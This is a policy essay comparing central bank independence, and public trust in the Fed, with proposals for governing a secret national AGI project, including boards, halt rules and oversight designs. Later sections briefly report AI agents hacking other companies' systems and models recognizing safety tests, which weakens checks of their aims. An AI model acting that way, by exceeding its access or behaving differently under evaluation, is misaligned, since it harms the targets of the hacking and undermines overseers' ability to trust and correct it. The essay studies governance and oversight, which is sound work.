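The ECB already has a narrow mandate, strong independence and a treaty ban on financing governments. Garicano (2026), in *Lessons from Europe on the Limits of Central Bank Independence*, argues that its independence weakens anyway, as emergency tools become permanent and anything that affects inflation, including the climate, can become a reason to act. Large government debts or a fragile financial system can also make a central bank reluctant to raise interest rates. Schnabel, a member of the ECB's executive board, therefore argues in the speech *The quiet erosion of central bank independence* that independence needs sound public finances and bank regulation as well as central banks that stay within their mandates.

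But Cochrane asked for limited tools as well as a limited mandate, and the ECB's tools are very broad. Van 't Klooster points out that a two-thirds majority of its governing council can adopt any method of monetary control it sees fit. The European experience suggests that a narrow mandate does little if officials can still choose almost any means of pursuing it.

Cochrane's plan has a different weakness, which he partly admits. Once a big enough crisis has started, refusing to intervene is unwise, so banks may take more risks because they expect Congress to suspend the rules. He proposes making crises rarer by having banks rely less on debt. Even if crises didn't become rarer, Congress would have to decide in public whether to suspend the rules, which is an improvement for anyone who objects to unelected officials choosing whom to rescue.

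### Success when nothing happens

Most central banks also work to prevent financial crises, which is harder to fit into the standard case for independence. Andrew Bailey argued this in *Central bank independence – in need of further thinking*, a speech at Columbia University in April 2026. Governments are tempted to relax banking rules to get more lending and growth, much as they are tempted to create inflation, so they have a similar reason to delegate. But Bailey called delegation of financial stability "a less robust contract". Carolyn Wilkins, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, drew the same contrast in her May 2026 slides for *Central Bank Independence: Mandates, Balance Sheets and Governance*. The table combines their points.

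| | Monetary policy | Financial stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | Can be a single number for inflation | Several aims, with no single number |
| Evidence of success | Inflation close to target | Often a crisis that did not happen |
| Feedback | Frequent inflation figures | Weaknesses may surface years later |
| Tools | Mainly one interest rate for everybody | Many rules, some for individual firms |
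| Lobbying | General public debate | Direct pressure from the firms affected |

The absence of a crisis is poor evidence that strict rules work, because there might not have been a crisis anyway. Suppose a country has a 5 percent chance of a banking crisis each year, and strict rules would halve it. The chance of ten years without a crisis would be about 60 percent under the old rules and 78 percent under the strict ones. Voters can therefore learn very little from ten quiet years about whether the rules work, and a crisis in the third year would not prove that the regulators had failed.

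Banks know what the rules cost them. Bailey observed that they lobby harder as the last crisis recedes, which is when regulators should be building up defenses. When he once quoted the economist Hyman Minsky's warning that people come to believe a new era has arrived, someone politely suggested that it was time to retire Minsky. Bailey saw the suggestion as an example of that belief.

Bailey proposed a single objective for both jobs, the value of money. Monetary policy would protect what a pound can buy, and financial stability policy would ensure that a pound in one bank account is worth the same as a pound in another. In OMFIF's *Governor Andrew Bailey’s rethink of central bank independence needs one more step*, the economist Biagio Bossone welcomes this and argues that it gives independence a firmer basis. The shared objective makes the link between the two jobs easier to explain, but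 a legislative committee still couldn't use it to tell whether a quiet year was the result of good regulation or luck. Bailey also left open whether protecting money covers everything that financial stability requires.

Wilkins focused on procedure, arguing that before using a powerful tool, officials should specify which mandate it serves, assess its costs and who would bear them, and plan how to stop using it. Outsiders should then review the results. These steps would have answered much of the German judges' complaint, and they would give legislators something to examine even when they can conclude little from the outcome.

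The defenders' claim that central bank decisions are technical is strong for regular interest rate votes, provided that elected politicians have chosen the inflation target or had a real chance to reject it. Britain meets this condition more clearly than the United States. The claim is weaker for quantitative easing, where officials choose among tools with very different winners and losers, and weakest for financial stability, where good results are hard to recognize. Bank regulation is therefore a closer precedent than interest rate setting for any body that aims to prevent a disaster, as an AGI project might in part.

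## Does public trust in central banks follow their results?

If people judged central banks by results, trust would fall when inflation rose and recover when it came down. Scharpf's concept of output legitimacy doesn't strictly depend on this, because it is an account of what makes decisions binding, which may differ from what people think makes them binding. But defenders of independence often assume that good results will maintain public trust, and there is now enough polling to test that assumption, at least for the United States.

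### Confidence in the Fed chair since 2001

Every April since 2001, the polling company Gallup has asked Americans how much confidence they have in the Fed chair "to do or recommend the right thing for the economy". When Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor, became chair in 2018, 45 percent expressed a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in him. His rating was 58 percent in 2020 and 55 percent in 2021. Over the following year inflation more than doubled, and confidence in Powell dropped to 43 percent. In 2023 it reached 36 percent, the lowest figure for any Fed chair, according to Gallup's *Americans Lack Confidence in Major Economic Leaders*.

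Up to this point, trust followed results. Inflation then fell from a peak of about 9 percent to about 3 percent, but confidence in Powell barely changed. Gallup reported it at 39 percent in 2024 and, in *Trump's First-Quarter Approval Rating Below Average, at 45%*, at 37 percent in 2025. One possible reason is that lower inflation doesn't bring prices back down, so shoppers were still paying much more than in 2020.

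The record low of 2023 was also barely below ratings from years of low inflation. Ben Bernanke's rating was 39 percent in 2012, and Janet Yellen's was 37 percent in 2014 and 38 percent in 2016. Neither ever got above 50 percent, while Alan Greenspan did in all five polls between 2001 and 2005. Unemployment was still high in 2012, and the Fed is responsible for employment too, so Bernanke's rating may partly reflect results, though this explanation fits Yellen's 2016 rating less well.

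### The president's party

Sharing the president's party predicts trust in the Fed better than any personal characteristic examined in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve* (Binder, Couture and Smit, 2025). The paper analyzes answers from 22,869 people in Gallup's April polls. In every year from 2001 to 2023, trust was highest among people who shared the president's party. After adjusting for age, sex, education and income, they were 24 percentage points more likely than independents to have confidence in the Fed chair, while supporters of the other party were only 4 points more likely. Having a college degree made a difference of 11 points.

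The gap between the president's party and the opposition has also grown. Binder and colleagues estimate that it was about 16 points before 2009, 20 points from 2009 to 2019, and 31 points from 2020 to 2023.

Partisans can change sides quickly, as Powell's ratings show. While Trump was president, an average of 62 percent of Republicans and 48 percent of Democrats had confidence in him. Under Biden, the averages up to 2023 were 28 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats. Inflation in those years may explain why Republicans lost confidence in Powell, but it doesn't explain why Democrats, who lived through the same inflation, trusted him more than before.

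Independents behave more as output legitimacy would predict. Gallup also asks whether people approve of how Powell does his job. It attributed a later decline in his approval entirely to independents, whose approval fell from 55 to 39 percent. So results seem to affect trust, but mostly among people who have no party to guide them.

The partisan pattern changed in January 2025. Binder and colleagues surveyed 3,145 people in two waves, five days before and five days after Trump's second inauguration. Democrats' average trust in the Fed's ability to stabilize inflation, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 4.7 before and 5.0 after. Republicans' averages were lower, at 4.1 and 4.3, although their candidate had won. The researchers suggest that the inflation of 2021 may have done lasting damage to Republicans' trust, or that the pandemic had made them more skeptical of experts in general.

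Republicans led again in Gallup's poll three months later, with 43 percent confident in Powell, compared with 37 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of independents. The earlier survey asked about the Fed and inflation, while Gallup asked about Powell personally, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Republicans' renewed confidence didn't last. In December 2025 only 34 percent of them approved of Powell, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated as His Nemesis Tops Popularity Poll*, although his overall approval rating of 44 percent was the highest of 13 national leaders in Gallup's *Americans End Year in Gloomy Mood*.

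In January 2026, after Trump had been attacking Powell for months and the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation of Powell, YouGov (2026) asked Americans which of the two men they would trust more to set interest rates. Overall, 44 percent chose Powell and 18 percent chose Trump. Democrats preferred Powell by 76 percent to 1, and Republicans preferred Trump by 40 percent to 17. Partisans may therefore be responding to what the president says about the Fed as well as to his party.

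### Most people don't connect the Fed with inflation

People can judge a central bank by its results only if they know which results it is responsible for. Binder and colleagues asked respondents how the 2024 election would affect inflation and why. Among those who expected it to raise inflation, 42 percent mentioned tariffs and 3 percent mentioned anything related to monetary policy. Among those who expected it to lower inflation, 48 percent mentioned Trump, often without naming a policy, and 5 percent mentioned monetary policy. All the respondents had just answered several questions about the Fed, so the 3 and 5 percent figures probably overstate how often people think of monetary policy.

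Economists care about trust partly because people who trust the central bank should expect lower inflation, which makes low inflation easier to achieve. Polls from 2017 to 2021 are consistent with this. People who had gained a lot of confidence in the Fed over the previous five years expected inflation 2.4 percentage points lower than people who had lost a lot. But trust explains little of the gap between the parties' inflation expectations. The president's supporters expected inflation 2.3 points lower than his opponents did, and 2.1 points lower after Binder and colleagues controlled for trust. In January 2025, Republicans expected prices to fall slightly over the next year while Democrats expected 6 percent inflation, even though Republicans trusted the Fed less.

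Other surveys find that people know little about central banks. Americans in one large sample put the Fed's inflation target at 5.65 percent on average, though some very high guesses pull that figure up. In Gallup's April 2025 poll, 14 percent had no opinion of Powell, more than for any other leader it covered. Hayo and Neumeier (2018) asked New Zealanders about the clause that lets their government override the central bank. About a third supported it, a third opposed it and a third were unsure.

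### Whose side is the Fed on?

People who know little about an institution may judge it by whether it seems to be on their side. *Perceived Political Bias of the Federal Reserve* (Kuang, Weber and Xie, 2024) surveyed 5,205 Americans and found that most Republican-leaning respondents thought the Fed favored Democrats, while most Democratic-leaning respondents thought it favored Republicans, which can't both be true. Many of these opinions are probably weak, because in a new survey by the same researchers on inauguration day in 2025, 57 percent described the Fed as neutral, 31 percent thought it favored the other party, and 12 percent thought it favored their own.

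More than 5,600 people took part in that second survey, and Kuang, Weber and Xie (2025), in *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public*, analyzed 5,532 of them. Participants rated their trust in the Fed and how far they agreed with five statements about its independence:

1. The law protects it from political interference.
2. It sets interest rates without needing approval from government officials.
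3. Its leaders get their jobs through expertise and not loyalty.
4. It controls its own budget.
5. It will not tolerate higher inflation to shrink the government's debt.

People who thought the Fed favored the other party rated it lower on everything. Compared with people who saw it as neutral, their trust in its ability was lower by almost 0.9 of a standard deviation of the underlying attitude, and their belief in its legal protection by about the same amount.

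People who thought the Fed favored their own party trusted it more than neutral respondents did, by 0.3 to 0.4 of a standard deviation. The paper's abstract reports that they also saw it as more independent, but they rated it higher on only two of the five statements, the third and fifth. They rated it lower on the second and fourth, and about the same on the first. The lower ratings came mainly from Republicans. Kuang and colleagues suggest that these Republicans expected the Fed to move toward Trump's policies and may not have minded. If so, some people trust the Fed because they think it is not fully independent.

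People who already dislike the Fed may conclude that it favors the other party, so these findings don't prove that seeing the Fed as an opponent causes distrust. To test what changes opinions, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see one of three messages or, in the control group, no message. The first message described the Fed's structure, including the governors' 14-year terms and the presence of both Republicans and Democrats on the FOMC. The second described its aims, high employment and stable prices, as nonpartisan goals that benefit everyone. The third described its record of raising interest rates quickly and bringing inflation down from 9 percent to about 3 percent. About 4,000 participants answered questions again a week later. The percentages below are derived from the paper's estimates, and an asterisk marks a difference from the control group that is significant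 at the 5 percent level.

| A week later, the share who... | No message | Structure | Aims | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| saw the Fed as politically neutral | 54 | 60* | 59* | 57 |
| had more trust that it cares about all Americans | 42 | 47* | 47* | 43 |
| had more trust in its ability | 28 | 30 | 29 | 27 |
| saw it as more independent | 48 | 50 | 54* | 48 |

According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, all three messages raised trust, but a week later the message about the Fed's record had not raised either kind. People who had just read that message did find a Fed news article more reliable than the control group did, and this effect was larger than for the other two messages. Still, the one message about results had no lasting effect on trust, while messages about the Fed's procedures and aims had some, which fits poorly with the idea of output legitimacy.

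The effects are small and depend on the wording. Binder and colleagues also told some participants how governors get their jobs, adding that Trump had appointed Powell and Biden had reappointed him. This evidence of support from both parties, which they thought might reassure people, had no effect on trust and slightly lowered belief in the Fed's independence. The drop was mainly among Democrats, who may have been put off by Trump's name. A message that senators increasingly vote on nominees along party lines lowered both trust and perceived independence. *Central Bank Communication as Public Opinion?* (Baerg, Duell and Lowe, 2025) found that in Germany, information from the ECB had the strongest effects on people who already supported the bank, so it may be least effective with the people the bank most needs to persuade.

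Bad results are easier to communicate. In *Fed Up*, Anson (2024) found that messages linking the Fed's actions to rising inflation lowered "specific support", or satisfaction with what an institution is currently doing. Messages about the size of the Fed's balance sheet lowered "diffuse support", a more general attachment to the institution. Tucker's hope that a central bank can stay legitimate after a failure depends on diffuse support, so it is a little worrying that a fact about bond purchases can weaken it.

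### Who would set interest rates instead?

A person can distrust the Fed and still want it to be independent. DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025), in *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, studied support for independence directly in a preregistered experiment. They recruited about 1,500 Americans in August 2024, two weeks after Biden left the presidential race. Everyone first read an explanation of interest rates and the Fed's independence. Nearly half then wanted no change to that independence, about 30 percent wanted less and under 20 percent wanted more.

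Some participants then learned that the president would probably gain power over interest rates if the Fed became less independent. Their support for independence was 0.24 standard deviations higher than the control group's. Many people who want a less independent Fed apparently haven't considered who would control interest rates instead.

Other participants read the same message and polling news suggesting that either Trump or Harris was likely to win. Among people who identified with a party, those who read that their own candidate was ahead supported independence 0.13 standard deviations less than those who read only about the president's power, but still slightly more than the control group. Reading that the opposing candidate was ahead seemed to increase support further, but that difference was not statistically significant. The effect of the election news came mostly from Democrats.

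The real election had a similar effect. Among 1,022 of the same people questioned again after Trump won, Democrats had become more supportive of central bank independence and Republicans less. Other events in those three months could have contributed, though it's hard to think of one that would push the two parties in opposite directions. Different opinions about interest rates don't explain the split, because Republicans and Democrats gave very similar answers about whether higher or lower rates would be better for them personally.

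People who said that inflation had hurt them were somewhat more supportive of central bank independence, and trust in the Fed was only weakly related to that support. So bad results don't automatically make people want politicians to take over the central bank. Many seem to value its independence as a check on a president they distrust. This kind of support would be of little use to an AGI project that answered to the president.

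### Why acceptance doesn't settle the matter

Public acceptance has practical value for a central bank, because politicians can more easily weaken an unpopular institution. But it is a poor guide to whether the institution has a right to rule. Between Trump's first term and Biden's, Republicans' confidence in the Fed chair fell by more than half while Democrats' confidence rose, even though the Fed's legal mandate, powers and chair stayed the same. If the Fed's right to set interest rates came from public acceptance, an election would have weakened that right over Republicans and strengthened it over Democrats.

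People can also accept a central bank's results because they are mistaken about its target. Someone who believes the Fed is aiming for inflation of 5 or 6 percent might be content with 5 percent, although the Fed would be missing its target badly.

A defender could answer that only informed acceptance should count. The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about central banks support them more. Hayo and Neumeier found that New Zealanders who knew more about their central bank were more supportive of its independence, and Binder and colleagues found that Americans who felt familiar with the Fed trusted it more. But DiGiuseppe and colleagues found that knowledge of the Fed was not a strong predictor of support for its independence. People who say they know the Fed well also tend to have higher incomes and more education, so their approval may partly reflect how well they have done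 economically.

Even if everyone were well informed, a majority might approve of a policy that treats a minority unfairly. For example, savers who benefit from higher interest rates could outnumber the workers who lose their jobs because of them, so a poll could show broad support even if the workers had been treated unfairly.

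## What would a secret AGI project be, and who would govern it?

A secret AGI project is still hypothetical. In December 2026 private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable AI systems, and the US government has not announced an AGI project of its own. Several writers have nevertheless predicted or planned one. In such a plan, a law could insulate any of three bodies from politicians:

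1. the project, meaning the researchers, engineers and managers who build AGI,
2. a board that decides whether the project may train a new system or start using one, and
3. a regulator outside the project that supervises AI developers in general.

The board is most like the FOMC. The project is more like the New York Fed's trading staff, who carry out the FOMC's decisions, and the regulator is like a bank supervisor. Insulating the board from the president is easier to defend than insulating the project, because it would mainly protect the board's freedom to refuse the people who build AGI, whereas insulating the project would give those people more freedom.

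### How secret could it be?

In the chapter "The Project" of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading American labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national security project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might stay privately owned and work for the government much as Boeing does.

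Aschenbrenner argued for secrecy mainly to prevent theft. A trained AI system consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a spy who copied them would have the whole system without having to train it. He thought no private company could protect the weights from China's intelligence services, so the government would have to vet and monitor researchers and guard the data centers. He also argued that a country with a secure lead over its rivals could use some of that lead to work on safety, while companies racing one another could not.

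That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, think the right precedent is the Apollo moon program, which was public and civilian and cost about the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project, 0.4 percent a year. In their view, secret military development would concentrate power and make people suspicious of AI. But they want to protect expensive models from theft, so they disagree with Aschenbrenner mostly about how much to classify.

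Fear of a rival can also be mistaken. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed bad estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. It proposes that a separate office track China's progress, because the people building AGI could use an exaggerated threat to justify going faster.

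The project's existence would be hard to hide from rivals. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris 2025), two researchers at Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists, who all agreed that the data center would use too much energy to escape rivals' notice. Splitting it among several states would expose the links between the sites to attack. A government that denied having a project would mostly be deceiving its own citizens.

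The secrets worth keeping are the weights, the research methods and some test results, and there is no obvious time when they become safe to publish. The Fed could publish an FOMC directive after a month because traders could no longer exploit it, but stolen weights remain useful until much better systems replace them.

### Who could stop it?

The Manhattan Project is a poor model of oversight. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. Aschenbrenner didn't want to repeat this lack of oversight and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Otherwise he relied on existing institutions. He argued that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders already stop the US military from seizing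 power, whereas special governance arrangements at AI companies collapsed the first time they came under pressure.

Harris and Harris doubt that existing institutions are enough to govern the project. A political appointee overseeing it on a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. They propose borrowing from the nuclear chain of command, with several people signing off independently on major decisions and the project's leaders answering to elected officials. Staff could make some urgent decisions within narrow limits and would have to refer the others upward. Overseers would also talk directly to researchers, because lab leaders and their policy teams now filter much of what the government hears.

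As Harris and Harris recognize, the comparison with nuclear weapons is incomplete because a weapon's crew can choose little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while someone using a powerful AI system can give it almost any instruction. They leave open how to check those instructions, how many people should sign off and which decisions count as major.

Hastings-Woodhouse has a more detailed plan for a US government project, without taking a position on whether there should be one. The summary announces four priorities but lists three: keep assessing how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, stay able to abandon the race, and plan for what happens after AGI. Seven safety features follow:

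1. Staff report dangerous capabilities quickly, and the law protects those who raise concerns.
2. Clear danger thresholds trigger a halt.
3. A board approves or rejects the main steps.
4. Auditors examine the safety work, and a separate team estimates the risk.
5. An office tracks rivals and plans for crises, including threats of war.
6. A research program develops ways to verify international agreements.
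7. The project limits how far AI systems may take over its own research.

The board would be civilian, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Before each major step, engineers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low. A supermajority of the board would have to agree before the main training run, after it, before staff began using the system, and each time the system got access to more data or computers.

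Any member of the technical staff could briefly stop a training run, much as a Toyota worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. A longer halt would need approval from more senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president and the board could each stop the project, but the president could not overrule the board's refusal to resume it.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes much of this from two US nuclear agencies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety. The Energy Department can reject the board's recommendations, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make binding rules, so the commission is the better model for the AGI board's powers.

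It is less clear who counts as an expert on AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and their familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how they judged the danger. The proposal is to pick board members who understand these risks. That would probably produce a more cautious board than one picked at random from AI researchers, much as Rogoff's ideal central banker dislikes inflation more than the public does. Whoever appointed the board would then partly be deciding how much risk the country should accept.

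The board would rule only on technical safety and leave military and diplomatic questions to others. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that safety overlaps with these questions, since fear of a rival could make the board tolerate more risk. The plan mostly doesn't address the problem of concentrated power, though it recommends preparing for a power grab by people inside the project. A perfectly reliable system might pass every safety check even if the president wanted to misuse it.

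The project might also start before the board exists. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and compel companies to accept national defense contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading might allow a president to centralize AGI development under the act, although it is disputed whether that would work without Congress or the courts. Congress would still have to pass a law to give the board its powers. By contrast, Congress gave the Fed both its power and its governing structure.

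Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, proposes involving Congress earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads that forecasting group, objects to building AGI in secret. Marsh proposes a joint congressional committee, set up for two years, that could demand confidential information from the labs and discuss classified material. It would have its own specialist staff, because very few members of Congress know much about AGI. The committee couldn't approve or stop a training run, but its members would know enough to write laws for a project before a crisis forced one on them.

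### Does it have to be a national project?

Marsh describes four broad plans, of which only the second closely resembles a secret national project:

- Plan A: the United States and China agree to slow down, and each can check that the other complies.
- Plan B: the US government builds a lead of at least a year, then spends it on making AI controllable.
- Plan C: companies lead, including some that are fairly concerned about safety.
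- Plan D: companies race with very little oversight.

Marsh considers Plan A by far the safest but the least likely. One objection to Plan B is that leaders could claim exclusive access to the best systems on strategic grounds and reject transparency because it would slow the country down. This objection applies less to Plan A, because an agreement would give each country a reason to let the other inspect its large data centers. Marsh therefore wants governments to start work on a register of AI chips and on equipment that would let a data center run existing models but not train new ones.

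Bostrom would leave AGI with one or more companies and let people and governments all over the world buy shares. The host government could still block unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalize the companies. Treaties, foreign shareholders and data centers abroad would make that promise harder to break.

Bostrom argues that this would be more inclusive than an American project, which would exclude about 96 percent of humanity. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has an equal share, to 1, where one person has everything. An American project in which every citizen had an equal stake would score 0.96, while global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

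This comparison is about ownership, but votes could be distributed quite differently. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote and founders' shares could carry 1,000. If founders' shares made up 1 percent of the total, they would carry 91 percent of the votes. However, Bostrom says votes should ideally be spread widely too.

The promise not to nationalize is also time-inconsistent. A government would gain little by seizing the company early on, but would be strongly tempted to once AGI was close. Both Aschenbrenner and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) predict that a government would intervene at that point.

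Forethought, a research group, considers the more extreme possibility that the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government. Whoever governs the project would by default decide the AGI's rules and who may change them. If the AGI then improved itself very quickly, the project might become stronger than all other countries combined. Forethought claims only that the evidence can't rule this out.

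That possibility favors a coalition of democratic governments, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because a country might otherwise gain votes by creating large numbers of digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, and the members would negotiate a new one with AGI's help.

Forethought concedes that, of the possible developers, a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could take it over. Government control removes that check, and the coalition is meant to replace it. The expiry date is weaker protection, because a project strong enough to govern the world could refuse to renegotiate. Members would need some way to enforce the date before the project became that strong.

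The table compares the proposals. They seldom discuss legitimacy directly, so the last column is an interpretation of their arguments.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who checks them | What stays secret | Main claim to legitimacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merged national project (Aschenbrenner) | Government chain of command | Congress and the courts | Weights and research | Elections and established institutions |
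| Nuclear-style chain of command | Several officials together, under elected leaders | Overseers with direct access to researchers | Weights, research and information behind major decisions | Elections, supported by process |
| Expert board | The board on safety, others on strategy | Auditors, the president and Congress | Strategically sensitive information | Process, under a law from Congress |
| Open global investment | Company directors and managers | Shareholders and governments | Mainly the company's technology | Property rights and broad ownership |
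| Democratic coalition | Member governments, by weighted vote | The other members | Not specified | Elections in the member countries |
| US-China agreement (Plan A) | Both governments | Each other, and a committee of Congress | Less than in a race | Elections on the American side, and safer results |

None of these proposals relies on results alone. This is sensible, because people who promise that a project will win a race or prevent a disaster can't show those results when they ask for power.

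### Why insulate it from elected leaders?

The main concern in these proposals is misuse. A dictator today needs police, soldiers and officials who obey. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate much of their work, along with propaganda and intelligence analysis, which would make a coup easier. The generals Aschenbrenner describes couldn't block an illegal order by refusing it if AGI could carry it out without them.

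This resembles Tucker's constitutional argument that presidents shouldn't control the creation of money. But the managers of an independent project could misuse AGI too, so the argument doesn't show that such a project should control it. The argument instead supports dividing control so that nobody can use the system alone, as Harris and Harris recommend.

The economists' argument about credible commitment also applies here. Before the project starts, elected leaders could easily promise to stop if the system looks dangerous, but they would be tempted to break that promise later. Aschenbrenner imagined a situation in which the safety tests are ambiguous and a three-month delay would help, but spies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A leader who had sincerely promised to pause might well carry on.

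A board with a binding veto would make the promise more believable. A rival government would have less reason to rush if it expected the United States to stop at a dangerous point. But the rival would have to know that the board existed and that its veto worked, which would be impossible under total secrecy. Similarly, Harris and Harris want the United States to commit publicly to democratic oversight because other countries would then have more reason to side with it than with China.

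### What the US government was doing in late 2026

The government's formal role so far has been to ask companies for access and cooperation. An executive order on June 2, 2026 asked them to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models (the most capable ones) before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the arrangement was voluntary and gave the government no authority to block a release.

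A voluntary system can still influence companies. In April, Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release, and it widened access in July only after the federal government signed off (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). The public knows little about the standards behind such decisions. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

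On September 29 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and a nonbinding accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. On December 3 the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed to set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. One was to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

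Others want the government to go further. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that in June President Trump was open to some form of public "partnership" in AI companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for full public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues the opposite. Gadinis lists three proposals for regulators: Senator John Thune's for an office with power to block a model's release, Bernie Sanders's for a cabinet agency, and the Treasury's for an industry body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which is roughly the opposite of insulating decisions from politicians.

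In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2026) makes the proposal closest to a central bank. He recommends a regulator with about five members and thinks there is a good argument for making it independent. He also notes that the Supreme Court has rejected independent agencies in general but made an exception for the Fed. However, this commission would supervise AI rather than build it, and the comparison with the Fed is limited to that legal exception.

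Other links between the two fields are looser. In an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, Steele (2026) draws lessons for AI from the financial industry's attempts to regulate itself. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, had joined the trust that helps oversee the company, though his appointment isn't an argument for the Fed's model.

There appears to be no detailed published comparison of independent central banks with a secret AGI project. Anyone making one has to combine two separate literatures, one on why people should accept the power of central banks and one on who should control AGI.

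## Could the aims of an AGI project be written into a mandate?

Tucker's conditions for delegating power are the strictest that any defender of central banks has worked out, so an AGI project that met them would have a good claim to similar insulation. Five of them concern the job being delegated. Government must have trouble keeping its promises, the tools must work predictably, the job must not involve big choices about who gains, society's preferences must be fairly settled, and legislators must be able to specify the goal. An AGI project easily meets the first condition, but has great difficulty meeting the last two.

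### Promises about safety

Elected leaders would be tempted to cut safety work to win a race, much as they are tempted to cut interest rates before an election. They might also use AGI for partisan ends, such as planning a campaign or searching for damaging information about opponents. An AI system built to follow orders might comply without the persuasion Nixon had to use on Burns.

The case for binding leaders in advance may be even stronger for AGI than for monetary policy. In Barro and Gordon's model, a government partly keeps its promise because it fears that the public will distrust it next year. But if the first country to build AGI gains a lasting lead, a leader who breaks a safety promise to get there first may never suffer for it. Later distrust is also no deterrent if breaking the promise leads to a catastrophe.

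However, leaders sometimes have good reasons to change their plans. Kydland and Prescott assumed that the government knows exactly what its actions will do, so it has nothing to learn. Leaders of an AGI project might learn that a rival really is ahead, or that a safety test was too strict. A board that ignored such news would resemble Rogoff's conservative banker, who responds too little to shocks. Britain handles this problem with a temporary override. But a government can reverse an interest rate decision after three months, while it may not be able to reverse the use of a dangerous system. This favors Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that the president can stop the project but not restart it over the board's refusal, even though it would sometimes make leaders wait when they should act.

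### Can the project rely on its tools?

Central bankers know that raising interest rates tends to lower inflation, though not exactly when or by how much. An AGI board's main tool, refusing permission, is at least as dependable, because a system that nobody trains can't hurt anyone.

Developers can also predict some of the effects of training. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a measure of how well the model does this can forecast how strong it will be after pretraining.

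The tools for making a capable system safe are much less reliable than a central bank's, and a central bank would fail Tucker's test if raising rates sometimes increased inflation. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the main methods of checking a model's aims to work less well as models improve, partly because models will more often recognize tests (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

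A defender could reply that people already apply this condition leniently. Money and Banking concedes that regulators are far from able to predict how much their newer tools will strengthen the financial system, but still finds the case for an independent Fed compelling. That reply works better for a board that can refuse permission than for the people building AGI, because refusal, the board's main tool, works even when the safety methods don't.

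### Who gains, and what do people want?

A board that only blocked dangerous systems would make fairly small distributional choices, since almost everybody loses from a catastrophe. Delay hurts some people, such as patients waiting for a drug that AI might help discover, and gives workers whose jobs are at risk more time. But legislators could weigh these effects when deciding how much risk to allow.

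An AGI project would involve much bigger choices than a central bank makes, including who could use AGI and who would own what it produced. Forethought speculates that the first project to develop superintelligence might automate more than 99 percent of the economy or disarm other military powers. Even a small part of that would shift power far more than an interest rate decision does. Defenders of quantitative easing say that governments can use taxes to offset its effects on wealth, but a legislature can offset the effects of a body it has created only while it is more powerful than that body.

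People agree more about inflation than about AGI. Hardly anyone wants 10 percent inflation, and the main disagreement is about how many jobs to risk to bring it down. With AGI, people disagree about whether to build it at all, how fast to build it, whom it should serve and what values it should have.

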